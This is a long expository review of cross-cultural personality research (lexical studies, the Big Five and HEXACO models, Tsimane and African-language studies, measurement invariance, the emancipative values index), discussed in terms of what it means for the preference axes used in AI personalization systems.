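Defenders of the Big Five can point to the same data. De Raad and colleagues could identify the five factors in eight of their 11 taxonomies, and five factors extracted from the merged data were a fair version of the Big Five. So the five do recur, if approximate matches count. However, ten of the 11 taxonomies are European, and the other is Filipino. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) found that the Big Five had appeared readily in only seven of the 15 languages they counted. The match is best in Germanic and Slavic languages. In Chinese it was marginal when people rated themselves and quite poor when they rated someone they knew.

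A second group of researchers argues for six factors, a model that grew out of failures to find the Big Five. In 1994 Szirmák and De Raad did not find the expected five factors in Hungarian, and their results pointed to a sixth. Studies of Italian, French and Korean found similar structures. In 2004 Ashton and colleagues showed that six-factor solutions from seven languages had fairly consistent content. Many studies that had confirmed the Big Five also produced these six when researchers extracted one more factor.

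The new factor is honesty-humility, which contrasts words such as "sincere" and "modest" with "greedy" and "sly". Adding it also changes the meaning of agreeableness, which is now mainly about patience, with "peaceful" and "tolerant" at one end and "hot-headed" and "quick-tempered" at the other. In the Big Five, a hot temper belongs partly to neuroticism, and agreeableness is more about sympathy. Someone who is generous and warm but loses their temper easily would probably score as agreeable on the Big Five and disagreeable on the six-factor model. A designer who adds an axis called "agreeableness" has to choose between these two meanings, and the name doesn't show which one it refers to.

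The evidence that the six-factor model is universal is about as strong as the evidence for its rival. Its average congruence is also 0.75, so it adds a dimension without replicating less well. But Saucier points out that Ashton and colleagues included only studies that already showed the six-factor pattern. He avoided this selection by using all eight studies with broader word lists, and found six recurrent factors that were recognizably similar. In American data, these factors also predicted important outcomes better than the Big Five alone.

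Ashton and Lee defended their model against the finding that only three factors replicate. They disputed how to interpret congruence coefficients, whether agreeableness and honesty-humility are separate in three of the languages, and whether the comparison should have included a study with a different six-factor structure. De Raad's team replied in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (Di Blas, 2010) that it saw no reason to change its conclusion.

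This dispute is partly about how much similarity is enough. A similarity of 0.75 may be enough for a textbook on human personality to describe a common factor, but a product that gives users in two countries different answers because of their scores needs a closer match.

### Three African languages

Until 2019, researchers had published no lexical study from sub-Saharan Africa, where people speak nearly a third of the world's languages. Thalmayer and colleagues began with Maa, spoken by Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania, and Supyire, spoken by farmers in Mali.

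The researchers studying the Maasai had to change the method considerably. Maa speakers often describe character with verbs, such as *lúbo*, "to be greedy", so a list of adjectives would have missed much of the vocabulary. The same is true of Swahili, where only about 7% of the words for personality are adjectives, compared with 38% in Dutch (De Raad, Volungevičienė and colleagues, 2023, *Kernel structure of the combined English, Dutch, and Polish personality type-nouns*). Most of the Maasai participants could not read, so an interviewer read out 203 words and showed the answer scale as a bucket filling with water. Each person described someone they admired and then, if willing, someone they thought less of, because rating oneself is unusual in such communities.

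After finding the factors in each language, the researchers tested the imported models. For each factor in a model, they made a short scale from local words with the right meaning. They counted the factor as replicated if its scale correlated at least 0.70 with a factor from the local data. At 0.70, the two share about half their variance. Thalmayer, Job and colleagues (2020) followed with a larger study of Khoekhoegowab, a click language of Namibia. Their paper, *ǂŪsigu*, takes its title from the Khoekhoegowab word for personality and character.

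| Language | Participants | Factors in the best local solution | Imported models that matched | Imported models that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maa | 166 | 5 | Two factors | Three, five and six factors |
| Supyire | 115 | 10 | Two factors | Three, five and six factors |
| Khoekhoegowab | 622 | 11 | One factor (strongly), two and three factors (moderately) | Five and six factors |

The local factors, none of which is an obvious part of the Big Five, are more interesting than the failures. In Supyire, one factor contrasts diligence with laziness and includes words for fine differences in degree, and another combines hurry with worry. Khoekhoegowab has a factor for intrusive gossip and another for haughty self-respect.

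Words for openness were almost absent from Maa and Supyire. Thalmayer and colleagues had to add a Maa word for imagination to their survey because no common word had that meaning. Words for extraversion were also scarce. The researchers' explanation is that North Americans meet many strangers, which makes differences in sociability easy to see. They caution that a missing word shows only that people seldom need to talk about a trait, not that the trait is absent.

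The first two studies are too small to support firm conclusions. The Maa test of the imported models used only the 154 descriptions of less admired people, because the descriptions of admired people were nearly all alike. The analysis included 169 words, more than the number of descriptions, and factors from so little data are unstable. Participants also answered "no" or "yes" 98% of the time, although the scale had other options.

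The Khoekhoegowab study is better evidence because it had almost four times as many participants as the Maa study and its researchers interviewed speakers about what the words meant. The three-factor model did better there than in the earlier studies, which suggests that small samples may have contributed to its earlier failure. But the five- and six-factor models failed again. Thalmayer, Mather and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Cross-Cultural Big Two* that the two-factor model replicates across cultures better than its current rivals, and they have begun to build a questionnaire for it.

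### Concepts that most languages have

A language can have a word for a trait even if that word belongs to a different factor than in other languages, so researchers have also looked for single concepts that recur. Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar searched the dictionaries of 12 languages that developed far from one another, from Inuktitut in the Arctic to Wik-Mungkan in Australia. They found 28 English words that appeared in the translations in every dictionary. These include "good", "bad", "stupid", "angry", "jealous" and "disobedient", and physical descriptions such as "big" and "old".

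Counting exact words misses some matches, because one translator may write "smart" where another writes "intelligent". To catch these matches, *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages* (Wood, Gurven and Goldberg, 2020) sorted the entries into 100 groups of near-synonyms. It also added a language from Bolivia. Two raters agreed that nine groups occurred in all 13 languages: cheerfulness, lethargy, rudeness, stinginess, deceit, laziness, fear, intelligence and stupidity. Another six occurred in at least 12, including courage, conceit and cunning.

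Most of these concepts are narrow, and most are unflattering. They are also no more central to the Big Five than other concepts. The correlation between how many languages had a concept and how strongly it loaded on a Big Five factor in English was 0.01. By the first rater's count, all 13 languages had stinginess, seven had the group "direct, frank and straightforward", six had "independent, autonomous and individualistic", and only three had "gregarious, extroverted and sociable".

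The absences are weaker evidence than the matches. One of the 12 original dictionaries had no entry for hunger, which its speakers surely feel and mention. Languages whose dictionaries listed more words for human attributes also had many more matches (a correlation of 0.84). Some of the languages that seem to have no word for frankness may have one that their dictionary left out.

### What this means for a long list of axes

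Replacing a personalization system's ninety axes with two or three would make them more portable but much less useful. The factor that recurs most widely in these studies separates good character from bad, and nearly everyone wants an assistant that is honest and kind. Almost all users would be at the same end of that axis, so it couldn't help the system choose between responses for any one of them.

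Narrow factors can also capture real differences within a language. Saucier notes that models with more factors tend to predict better but replicate less consistently. Thalmayer and colleagues describe a later analysis of the English words behind the Big Five, in which 20 fairly independent factors predicted outcomes better than five did. Researchers can thus find 20 factors in English, 11 in Khoekhoegowab and ten in Supyire, but the factors differ between languages. A long list of factors from one language may therefore describe its speakers well but people elsewhere poorly.

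De Raad and colleagues suggest a compromise in which personality tests share a core of two or three dimensions and researchers in each region add narrower ones. They place the Big Five among the regional extensions. A personalization system could do the same by keeping a few axes for all users and estimating the rest separately for each population. Developers would then need enough data from every population, and a short profile would save them less work if they had to build a new list of axes for each country.

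Breadth alone is not a reliable guide to which axes belong in the core. "Stingy" is a narrow concept that seems to exist everywhere, while sociability is central to the Big Five and hard to find in many small languages. The lexical results have little bearing on axes such as AlignX's tags for anime and weddings, because each tag records an interest in one subject and doesn't depend on several attributes going together. The axes most at risk of meaning different things in different populations are those that combine several attributes under one name, such as agreeableness or the need for autonomy.

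These studies are all about how people describe one another, which may differ from how they judge an assistant. Developers could apply the same method to preferences by collecting the words people in each country use to praise or criticize an assistant's answers, having users rate real responses with those words, and checking which words' ratings correlate. If "direct" correlated with "frank" in Ana's country and with "brief" in Ben's, the developers would find out before they settled on a list of axes.

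## The Big Five questionnaire across nations and among the Tsimane

Translated questionnaires reproduce the Big Five much more consistently than dictionary studies do, and designers rely on this consistency. *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality* (2026) lists "cross-cultural universality" among the model's advantages, citing a study of 50 cultures in which most participants were students. Results are less consistent outside universities. Psychologists disagree about whether the questionnaires measure the five traits badly there or whether traits combine differently in different societies.

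### Students in 56 nations

For *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits* (2007), Schmitt, Allik and colleagues collected answers to the Big Five Inventory from 17,837 people in 56 nations. People rate the questionnaire's 44 short statements about themselves, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be lazy", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Local researchers translated it into 28 languages, and usually a second person translated it back into English as a check.

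The answers formed five factors. Outside the United States, the loadings were almost identical to the American ones, with an overall congruence coefficient of 0.98. But more than half of the non-U.S. answers came from Europe, Canada and Mexico, so the results for separate regions are more informative.

| Region | Average congruence with the United States | Lowest congruence for any trait | Cronbach's alpha across the five traits |
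|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Oceania | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Western Europe | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Southern Europe | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.67–0.79 |
| South America | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67–0.79 |
| East Asia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Middle East | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.65–0.75 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.57–0.77 |
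| Africa | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55–0.68 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of one scale. For K items with an average correlation of c, it is

α = Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.77, while an average correlation of 0.1 gives 0.47. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Eight of the ten regions have an average congruence above 0.90, and Schmitt and colleagues regard even 0.84 as clearly better than chance. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes personality structure as a "near universal", a regularity that holds in most cultures but not necessarily all, and these figures fit that description.

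Most participants were college students, who may resemble Americans more than their compatriots do. That would raise the congruence figures. Six of the seven African samples answered in English and the Congolese sample answered in French. Answering in a second language could lower the figures.

Some translations also went wrong. In the German version, "can be tense" was translated as a phrase meaning "reacting in a somewhat relaxed manner". Schmitt and colleagues noticed this after collecting the data and reversed the answers from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They made similar corrections for Ukraine, Malaysia and South Korea. A reversed item is easy to spot because it correlates with the other items in the wrong direction. A slightly milder word would not change the direction of the correlation, but it would still shift the item's intercept.

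Shifted intercepts affect national averages, which look much less trustworthy than the factors. Schmitt and colleagues scaled the averages so that Americans have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On conscientiousness, Japan had the lowest average (37.8) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo the highest (55.7). If these scores were comparable, the average Congolese respondent would be more conscientious than about 97% of Japanese respondents. It seems at least as likely that people in the two countries have different standards for calling themselves lazy.

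Schmitt and colleagues compared their national averages with those from a longer Big Five questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, in 27 cultures. The correlations were about 0.45 for conscientiousness, neuroticism and extraversion, but only 0.27 for openness and 0.22 for agreeableness. A country's extraversion on the longer questionnaire correlated more strongly with its openness on the shorter one (0.73) than with its extraversion (0.43).

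Men's and women's average scores were correlated across countries, at 0.52 to 0.82, so the averages aren't random. But a translation or a national habit of answering could also produce this agreement, because it would affect both sexes alike. The 56-nation study therefore supports the existence of the five factors among students in most regions, but gives much weaker support for comparing scores between countries.

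### A questionnaire for people who mostly do not read

Bolivia was one of the 56 nations, represented by 181 college students who answered in Spanish. About 10,000 Tsimane live in the Bolivian lowlands, where they fish, hunt and farm. Only a quarter of the adults can read. For *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 632 Tsimane in 28 villages, who averaged 47 years of age and 1.2 years of schooling.

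The team translated the Spanish version into Tsimane, had another translator translate it back into Spanish, and discussed the differences until they agreed on a wording. Many items needed a phrase instead of a word. "Is clever and analytical" became a sentence meaning "knows how to 'see' things and can make things turn good". Tsimane has no word for art, so "few artistic interests" became "someone who does not like to play music, sing, tell stories, or draw". The researchers dropped "has an active imagination" because they found no version that people understood consistently. This left 43 items.

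A Tsimane research assistant read the items aloud in private. The answer scale was a row of five drawings that showed more and more of a person, from the legs alone to the whole body. Every participant first had a short lesson and a comprehension test, and none of them left an item unanswered.

The Big Five did not appear among the Tsimane. The scales' internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.69 for conscientiousness down to 0.31 for neuroticism. A five-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.72, below the 0.90 that researchers usually want. Its RMSEA of 0.059 is under the usual limit of 0.08, but RMSEA can look good when items hardly correlate, because even a poor model then leaves only small errors.

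Gurven and colleagues then looked for a subgroup or a correction that would reproduce the five factors. The table shows the average congruence between the Tsimane factors and those of American students, after the researchers rotated the Tsimane factors to match the American ones as closely as possible.

| Tsimane data | Average congruence |
|---|---|
| All 632 self-descriptions | 0.62 |
| People with schooling | 0.58 |
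| People without schooling | 0.63 |
| Spanish speakers | 0.56 |
| People who speak no Spanish | 0.60 |
| Corrected for acquiescence | 0.60 |
| Without items that nearly everyone accepted or rejected | 0.61 |
| Without negatively worded items | 0.76 |
| 430 descriptions of a husband or wife | 0.56 |

Removing the 16 negatively worded items (those that count against a trait, such as "is shy" for extraversion) was the only change that helped much, and 0.76 is still well below 0.90. It also raised alpha above 0.7 for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. But when all the items point the same way, a habit of agreeing can raise alpha by making answers look more consistent.

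The ratings by spouses were a good check because people may describe others more frankly than themselves. These ratings fit the Big Five worse than the self-ratings did, with an alpha of only 0.07 for neuroticism.

The researchers also interviewed 34 people a second time, about 14 months later. The correlation between scores in the two interviews averaged 0.43 across the five traits, compared with about 0.65 for Western adults. Agreeableness was the least stable, at 0.27. These figures are imprecise because the sample was so small, but a profile that changes this much in a year would be a poor basis for long-term personalization.

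Finally, the interviewer rated how each person behaved. People who seemed shy scored lower on extraversion (a correlation of −0.58), but also on openness (−0.51), agreeableness (−0.50) and conscientiousness (−0.43). So the scores reflected something real about people but didn't distinguish one trait from another.

### Prosociality and industriousness

When Gurven and colleagues derived factors from the data, two had high internal consistency. They called one prosociality. Its items came mainly from extraversion and agreeableness, including "talkative", "outgoing", "forgiving" and "trusting", but "original" had the highest loading. The other was industriousness, with items such as "energetic", "thorough", "perseveres", "inventive" and "reliable worker". Prosociality had an alpha of 0.88 and industriousness 0.83, and the two factors were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

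"Reserved" and "talkative" are near opposites in English, but among the Tsimane both counted toward prosociality. Gurven and colleagues think the Tsimane understood "reserved" as not boasting, since they admire people who speak confidently but modestly in public. Translators had carefully translated this item back and forth and checked it like all the others, but that did not prevent the change in meaning.

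The two Tsimane factors, prosociality and industriousness, only partly correspond to Big Five traits. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, match prosociality with agreeableness and industriousness with conscientiousness, but prosociality also includes most of the extraversion items, and being helpful belongs partly to industriousness. Tsimane relatives pool their work on food, so in practice someone who works hard is also being generous. The two factors also differ from the dynamism and affiliation found in dictionary studies, where being talkative and being kind usually belong to different factors.

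The evidence for exactly two factors is mixed. Industriousness appeared clearly in the spouses' ratings, with a congruence of 0.91. Prosociality had a congruence of 0.89, but only four of the items that defined it in their ratings also defined it in self-descriptions. However, prosociality was more stable over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two interviews, compared with 0.36 for industriousness.

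A single factor may also describe the Tsimane self-descriptions, because before rotation one factor accounted for 21% of the variation and the next for only 5%. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (2018), Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, including Gurven and von Rueden, reanalysed the Tsimane data and found one general factor, which they interpret as social effectiveness and consider a human universal. The same data had earlier been used as evidence that the Big Five is not universal.

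The five factors also failed to replicate among the Ache of eastern Paraguay, according to *Dimensional models of personality disorders*. Gurven and colleagues also point to warnings in earlier studies. In a 50-culture study from 2005, average congruence was below 0.90 only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria, but congruence for openness fell to 0.53 in Botswana and 0.56 in Nigeria, even though the respondents were mostly students.

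### The same countries by interview and on the internet

The Tsimane, a people of 10,000, could be a special case. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) uses 29 face-to-face surveys with 94,751 respondents in 23 low- and middle-income countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Many of the surveys came from a World Bank project on skills and employment, mostly in cities, and others covered farmers, entrepreneurs, civil servants and teenagers.

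For comparison, the researchers used data from 198,356 people from 14 of the same countries who had taken the Big Five Inventory on a website that told them their results. They used the same 15 items in both datasets, three for each trait. The table shows congruence with an American sample for some of these countries.

| Country | Interviews | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Serbia | 0.79 | 0.98 |
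| Colombia | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Kenya | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Vietnam | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Philippines | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Sri Lanka was the only country where the interviews gave better results than the internet data. In the internet data, all 15 items had their highest loading on the intended trait in ten of the 14 countries. In the interview data, this happened in two of 23 surveys, and on average about four of the 15 items loaded highest on the wrong trait.

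In the surveys, items meant for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.09 for items meant for different traits. The American figures were 0.45 and 0.10. Because the gap is so much smaller in the surveys, small disturbances can move an item from one factor to another.

City dwellers in Bolivia had a congruence of 0.84, compared with 0.62 among the Tsimane. Some of that gap may come from the city dwellers' shorter questionnaire, since Laajaj and colleagues note that congruence tends to be higher with fewer items. Still, a developer who validated the five traits on students or internet volunteers in Bolivia would have learned little about how the traits work among the Tsimane.

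Poor measurement can also hide what a trait predicts. In rich countries, conscientious people tend to earn more. Laajaj and colleagues found no significant relation between conscientiousness and income in ten of 14 countries, while emotional stability predicted income more consistently. Conscientiousness also had the most misplaced items, and emotional stability had the clearest factor. Perhaps conscientiousness matters less where people have fewer opportunities, but the scale measured it too poorly to show that. A developer who tested whether a preference score predicts users' choices could likewise discard a useful axis because its items were bad.

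### What correcting for acquiescence repairs

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is an obvious possible explanation. The usual correction uses pairs of opposite statements. Suppose someone answers 5 to "I am relaxed in stressful situations" and 4 to "I get nervous easily". The answers average 4.5, while a consistent person's would average 3. The correction treats the extra 1.5 points as acquiescence and subtracts them from each answer, leaving 3.5 and 2.5.

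Laajaj and colleagues averaged this excess agreement over three traits and subtracted it from every answer. The correction mattered most for agreeableness and openness, because the 15 items included no opposed statements for those traits. Without the correction, someone who agreed with every statement would look agreeable and open-minded.

The correction reduced the number of cases in which an item correlated negatively with the others for its trait from 17, across ten countries, to one. It did not restore the five factors, because the average congruence of 0.73 was calculated from the corrected data.

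The Tsimane results are consistent with this. Average acquiescence among the Tsimane was 0.23 points on the five-point scale, about the same as the 0.25 that other researchers found among Germans with little schooling. Correcting for it slightly lowered average congruence, from 0.62 to 0.60, although it improved the match for neuroticism.

The correction also assumes that everyone understands the paired statements as opposites. A Tsimane woman who calls herself both outgoing and reserved may mean that she is sociable and doesn't boast. An index that pairs those two words would count her answers as indiscriminate agreement, and the correction would alter two accurate answers.

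Very short scales are especially vulnerable. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities, once included a ten-item Big Five scale, with two items for each trait. One item in each pair counts for the trait and the other against it, as with "outgoing, sociable" and "reserved". Where many people agree with both, the two items correlate in the wrong direction, and no third item outweighs them. Ludeke and Larsen reported such correlations in 2017.

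*Structural validity and measurement invariance of the short version* (2022) compared answers to this scale from about 9,000 people in Germany, the Netherlands, Rwanda and South Africa. It found no measurement invariance between the two European and the two African countries, and the five-factor structure was imperfect even in Europe. The researchers chose Germany and the Netherlands because earlier work had found the five factors there, so the comparison shows how large the contrast can be but doesn't establish how common it is.

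### Schooling, interviewers and the way people answer

Like acquiescence, a lack of education seems to explain little of the low congruence, though it might make such abstract statements harder to judge. Only 25% of respondents in the World Bank surveys had been to college, compared with 81% of the internet volunteers, but congruence stayed at 0.73 when Laajaj and colleagues kept only the college-educated respondents. Schooling didn't help among the Tsimane either.

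Congruence rose with literacy, from about 0.5 in regions with low average scores on a reading test to about 0.7 in regions with high scores. But the relation was no longer statistically significant among regions within the same country, so it may reflect some other difference between countries.

The interviewers influenced the answers. On average, the interviewer's identity explained 5.3% of the variation in trait scores, and in some regions up to 25%. Interviewers usually work in different places, so part of this could reflect real differences between the people they met. But in two other surveys, Laajaj and colleagues had assigned interviewers at random, and the interviewer's identity still explained 9% of the variation in Kenya and 3% in Colombia.

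They also ran an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school. A randomly chosen 40% answered the items in an interview, and the rest filled in a paper form. The paper answers looked better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even the paper answers fell short of the internet data. Similar research in Germany found the five factors with both methods.

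Laajaj and colleagues conclude that several problems act together and that the five factors "may well be universal" but are hard to detect in such surveys. They argue that culture is unlikely to be the main cause, because the internet volunteers came from the same countries. This argument is strong for Serbia or Colombia but weaker where the volunteers answered in English, because someone in Ghana who takes personality tests in English for fun may live very differently from most Ghanaians.

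For a personalization system, the internet sample may be more relevant, since people who use an AI assistant are online and most can read. The volunteers in Zhu and colleagues' Big Five dataset were similar. The interview results matter more as assistants reach people who speak to them rather than type, or who use them through an employer or a public service.

### Fewer roles, fewer separate traits

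The questionnaire may instead be working properly. According to the niche-diversity hypothesis, traits become separate only in societies that offer many different ways to earn a living and a reputation. In UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science*, Gurven says that a more complex society has "more ways of 'being'". A large city has work for quiet, meticulous accountants and for disorganized but charming salespeople. Where nearly everyone farms, fishes and shares food with relatives, the same combination of qualities helps almost everybody, so those qualities tend to occur together.

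Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, tested three predictions of the hypothesis. In countries with more niches, the Big Five traits should be less correlated with each other, people should differ more on each trait, and personality should have more dimensions. They used answers from 685,089 people who took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online in English.

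Nobody has counted the niches in a country, so the researchers used an index that combines the variety of products a country exports, the share of its people who live in cities, and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers education, income and life expectancy. They used the alignment method to make the trait estimates as comparable as possible between countries.

The predictions about correlations and dimensions held, but the prediction that people would differ more on each trait failed. When a country's index was one standard deviation higher, the covariance between its traits was 0.52 standard deviations lower. The two successful results held after the researchers accounted for acquiescence, English proficiency, homicide and mortality rates, average trait levels, sample size and continent. They also held in the 42 countries where English is an official language.

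Durkee and colleagues counted dimensions with a measure that can take fractional values. For five traits, it ranges from 1, if they always rise and fall together, to 5, if they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The average country had 4.47 dimensions, and each standard deviation on the niche index added 0.13. Countries at opposite ends of the index, about four standard deviations apart, would therefore differ by roughly half a dimension.

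That effect is reliable but small, much smaller than the drop from five factors to two among the Tsimane. An internet survey in English leaves out the people whose traits should differ most from the Big Five, so the true effect may be larger. Durkee and colleagues similarly suggest that their sample may make the results conservative.

The niche index is also hard to separate from the competing explanation. It includes education, and people in richer, more urban countries probably have more practice with questionnaires. The same pattern appeared with export variety or urbanization alone, which helps somewhat, but both tend to rise with development.

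The analysis also assumes the Big Five from the start, so it can detect that two of the five traits have become more alike, but it can't find a new factor such as industriousness. Traits can also be more closely correlated in one country than in another even when the questionnaire has full measurement invariance, because invariance concerns the relation between each trait and its items. Durkee and colleagues separately found that invariance across the 115 nations was generally poor. They take this as consistent with their hypothesis, but it would also happen if respondents understood the English badly.

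Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Serbia has the same number of niches whether Serbs answer an interviewer or a website, so niche diversity can hardly explain why congruence was 0.79 in interviews and 0.98 online. The use of interviewers cannot explain Durkee and colleagues' results, because everyone in their data answered online. The most likely explanation is that poor measurement causes most of the large gap between interviews and the internet, and that social roles contribute to smaller differences among people who answer by the same method.

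### Better items or different axes

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the questionnaire is at fault, a designer should keep the five axes and improve the evidence for them. Laajaj and colleagues recommend balancing opposed statements, correcting for acquiescence, having people fill in the forms themselves where possible, translating carefully, and assigning interviewers at random. They also suggest developing tasks or observations of behaviour that don't rely on self-description.

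If traits really combine differently, better items would only measure the wrong axes more accurately. Among the Tsimane, extraversion and agreeableness had a correlation of 0.53. Random error in both scales hides part of the true relation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, which gives

0.53 / √(0.63 × 0.58) ≈ 0.88

A profile with separate axes for extraversion and agreeableness would then contain almost the same information twice. The designer would need to replace both with a single axis, such as prosociality, and add one for industriousness.

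A shared bias could also produce the correlation of 0.88. If people give flattering answers to every item, all the desirable traits will correlate. To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could work with Tsimane speakers to write several concrete items for each trait. Gurven and colleagues found that people there answer "In the past seven days, how many of those days did you go hunting?" more reliably than a request to rate how often they hunt. If sociability and kindness were no longer strongly correlated with such items, the fault would lie with the old questionnaire. If they remained strongly correlated in self-descriptions, spouses' ratings and observed behaviour, that would be strong evidence that personality varies along different axes among the Tsimane.

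A designer who responds to bad translations by building new axes for each country loses comparability unnecessarily. One who instead keeps rewriting items may eventually get the Big Five to appear, but only by discarding whatever local people's answers had in common.

Until the cause is clear, Laajaj and colleagues advise researchers to extract factors from the local data without naming them after the Big Five. This would suit a system that only needs to predict choices, but not a profile that users are meant to read and edit.

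### Scales chosen for invariance

Some questionnaires do better. The HEXACO questionnaire uses the six-factor model, which replaces neuroticism with emotionality. Kura, Rentzsch and Thalmayer (2025), in *Big Six Personality Traits in the Africa Long Life Study*, note that several studies have established invariance across countries for this and similar questionnaires, but only two included sub-Saharan Africa. García and colleagues tested a 60-item HEXACO in 2022, and Thalmayer and Saucier tested a related "Big Six" questionnaire in 2014. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a similar test of a short Big Five scale, with nearly representative samples. The table gives the results of these tests and those for Kura and colleagues' own scales.

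| Questionnaire | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short Big Five scale | 19, on all continents | Configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance |
| 60-item HEXACO | 18 | The same six factors overall, but different ones in Togo and Senegal |
| Big Six questionnaire | 33 | Configural invariance |
| Single-word Big Six scales | Kenya, Namibia and South Africa | Invariance, with items chosen for the metric level |

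Even among the good results, most do not establish scalar invariance, so a designer could not justify using the same cut-off for "extravert" in two countries. The 19-country scale also tended to be less reliable in countries with lower educational achievement, a strong correlation, so individual scores would be less accurate there.

Kura and colleagues tried to prevent the usual problems instead of correcting for them. They replaced full sentences with single words, such as "honest" or "shy", following a fixed opening phrase about what the person tends to be. Ordinary questionnaire items such as "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery" are awkward to translate and assume a certain way of life. A translated Big Six questionnaire had produced alphas between 0.26 and 0.53 among Khoekhoe speakers in Namibia.

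They selected the words in stages:

1. They started with 78 words that had recurred in several of the dictionary studies behind the HEXACO and belonged clearly to one factor.
2. Colleagues from the three countries removed words that many 18-year-olds would not know, which left 56.
3. The researchers gave these to 1,746 young people, who could also answer "I do not know this word".
4. For each trait, a program tried every possible set of five words and looked for the one with the best fit and reliability, on the assumption that loadings were equal in all three countries.
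5. It repeated this on 50 random halves of the data. The researchers chose the set that won most often, tested its invariance in the full sample, and made some final adjustments.

Repeating the search on random halves guards against choosing words that happened to work well in one set of answers. Kura and colleagues report that the resulting scales fit well and have measurement invariance across the countries. They aimed for metric invariance because they wanted to compare correlations, not national averages.

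The researchers acknowledge that traits drawn mostly from Western languages are unlikely to cover everything that matters locally. Participants also had to be able to read English.

The scales still have low reliability. Within single countries, alpha ranged from 0.27 for extraversion in Namibia to 0.65 for conscientiousness in South Africa and openness in Namibia. Short scales that cover a broad trait often have low alphas and can still be useful for studying groups. But Laajaj and colleagues note that tests used for decisions about individuals, such as university admissions, tend to need an alpha of 0.9. Taken at face value, an alpha of 0.40 means that 60% of the variation in scores is error. A user profile also describes an individual. Choosing a response matters less than deciding a university place, but a system that repeats the same mistaken choice every day needs better evidence than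 these scales provide.

Kura and colleagues also found that the relations of honesty, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness with mental health, physical health and religiosity matched findings from North America and Europe. The relations for extraversion and emotionality did not match, which the researchers attribute to cultural differences. These two scales also had the lowest alphas in the combined sample, at 0.40 and 0.45, so noisy scores may explain some of the missing relations.

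## The emancipative values index and whether invariance is required

Researchers who find that a trait questionnaire lacks invariance usually improve the questions or limit their comparisons, but some prominent scholars of values deny that comparing countries requires invariance. Their dispute with methodologists centres on the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel built from answers to the World Values Survey. Welzel defends the index by pointing to what it predicts, much as an engineer might defend a preference axis.

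### Twelve answers combined into one number

Emancipative values, in Welzel's sense, are support for people's freedom to choose how they live and for equal opportunities. The index uses 12 questions in four components:

| Component | Views that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Children should learn independence and imagination, and obedience is not a priority |
| Equality | Women have as strong a claim as men to jobs, political leadership and university education |
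| Choice | Homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justifiable |
| Voice | Free speech and more say for people, nationally and locally, should be priorities |

Welzel puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averages the three answers in each component, and then averages the four components. Someone who scores 1 on autonomy and equality and 0 on choice and voice gets 0.5, and so does someone with the opposite profile.

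Researchers mostly use the index to compare countries. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart place countries on a cultural map, with average emancipative values on one axis and secular values on the other. The *Online Appendix* (2022) to a *Journal of Democracy* article tracks the index in 74 countries with surveys at least 15 years apart. Political scientists also use the index to explain why some countries are more democratic than others.

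### Only one component holds up

In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) tested the index across the ten cultural zones into which Welzel groups countries. In the 2010–2014 survey wave, he had to drop at least one question in six zones before his software could fit the model. The table shows standardized loadings, which measure how strongly each component was related to the overall index, for five of the zones. The New West consists of English-speaking settler countries such as the United States, and the Indic East includes Pakistan and Bangladesh.

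| Component | New West | Latin America | Islamic East | Indic East | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.42 | not significant | 0.53 |
| Equality | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Choice | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.34 | not significant | 0.66 |
| Voice | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.80 | – | 0.23 |

In sub-Saharan Africa, a person's support for gender equality is almost unrelated to their scores on the rest of the index. The questions within the components also did not group together in the same way everywhere, so the index failed even the configural test.

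Part of this failure may come from the method. For the autonomy and voice questions, people pick a few priorities from a list, so choosing one makes them less likely to choose the others. Sokolov acknowledges that ordinary factor analysis does not suit such questions. But the equality questions have ordinary answer scales, and they failed as well.

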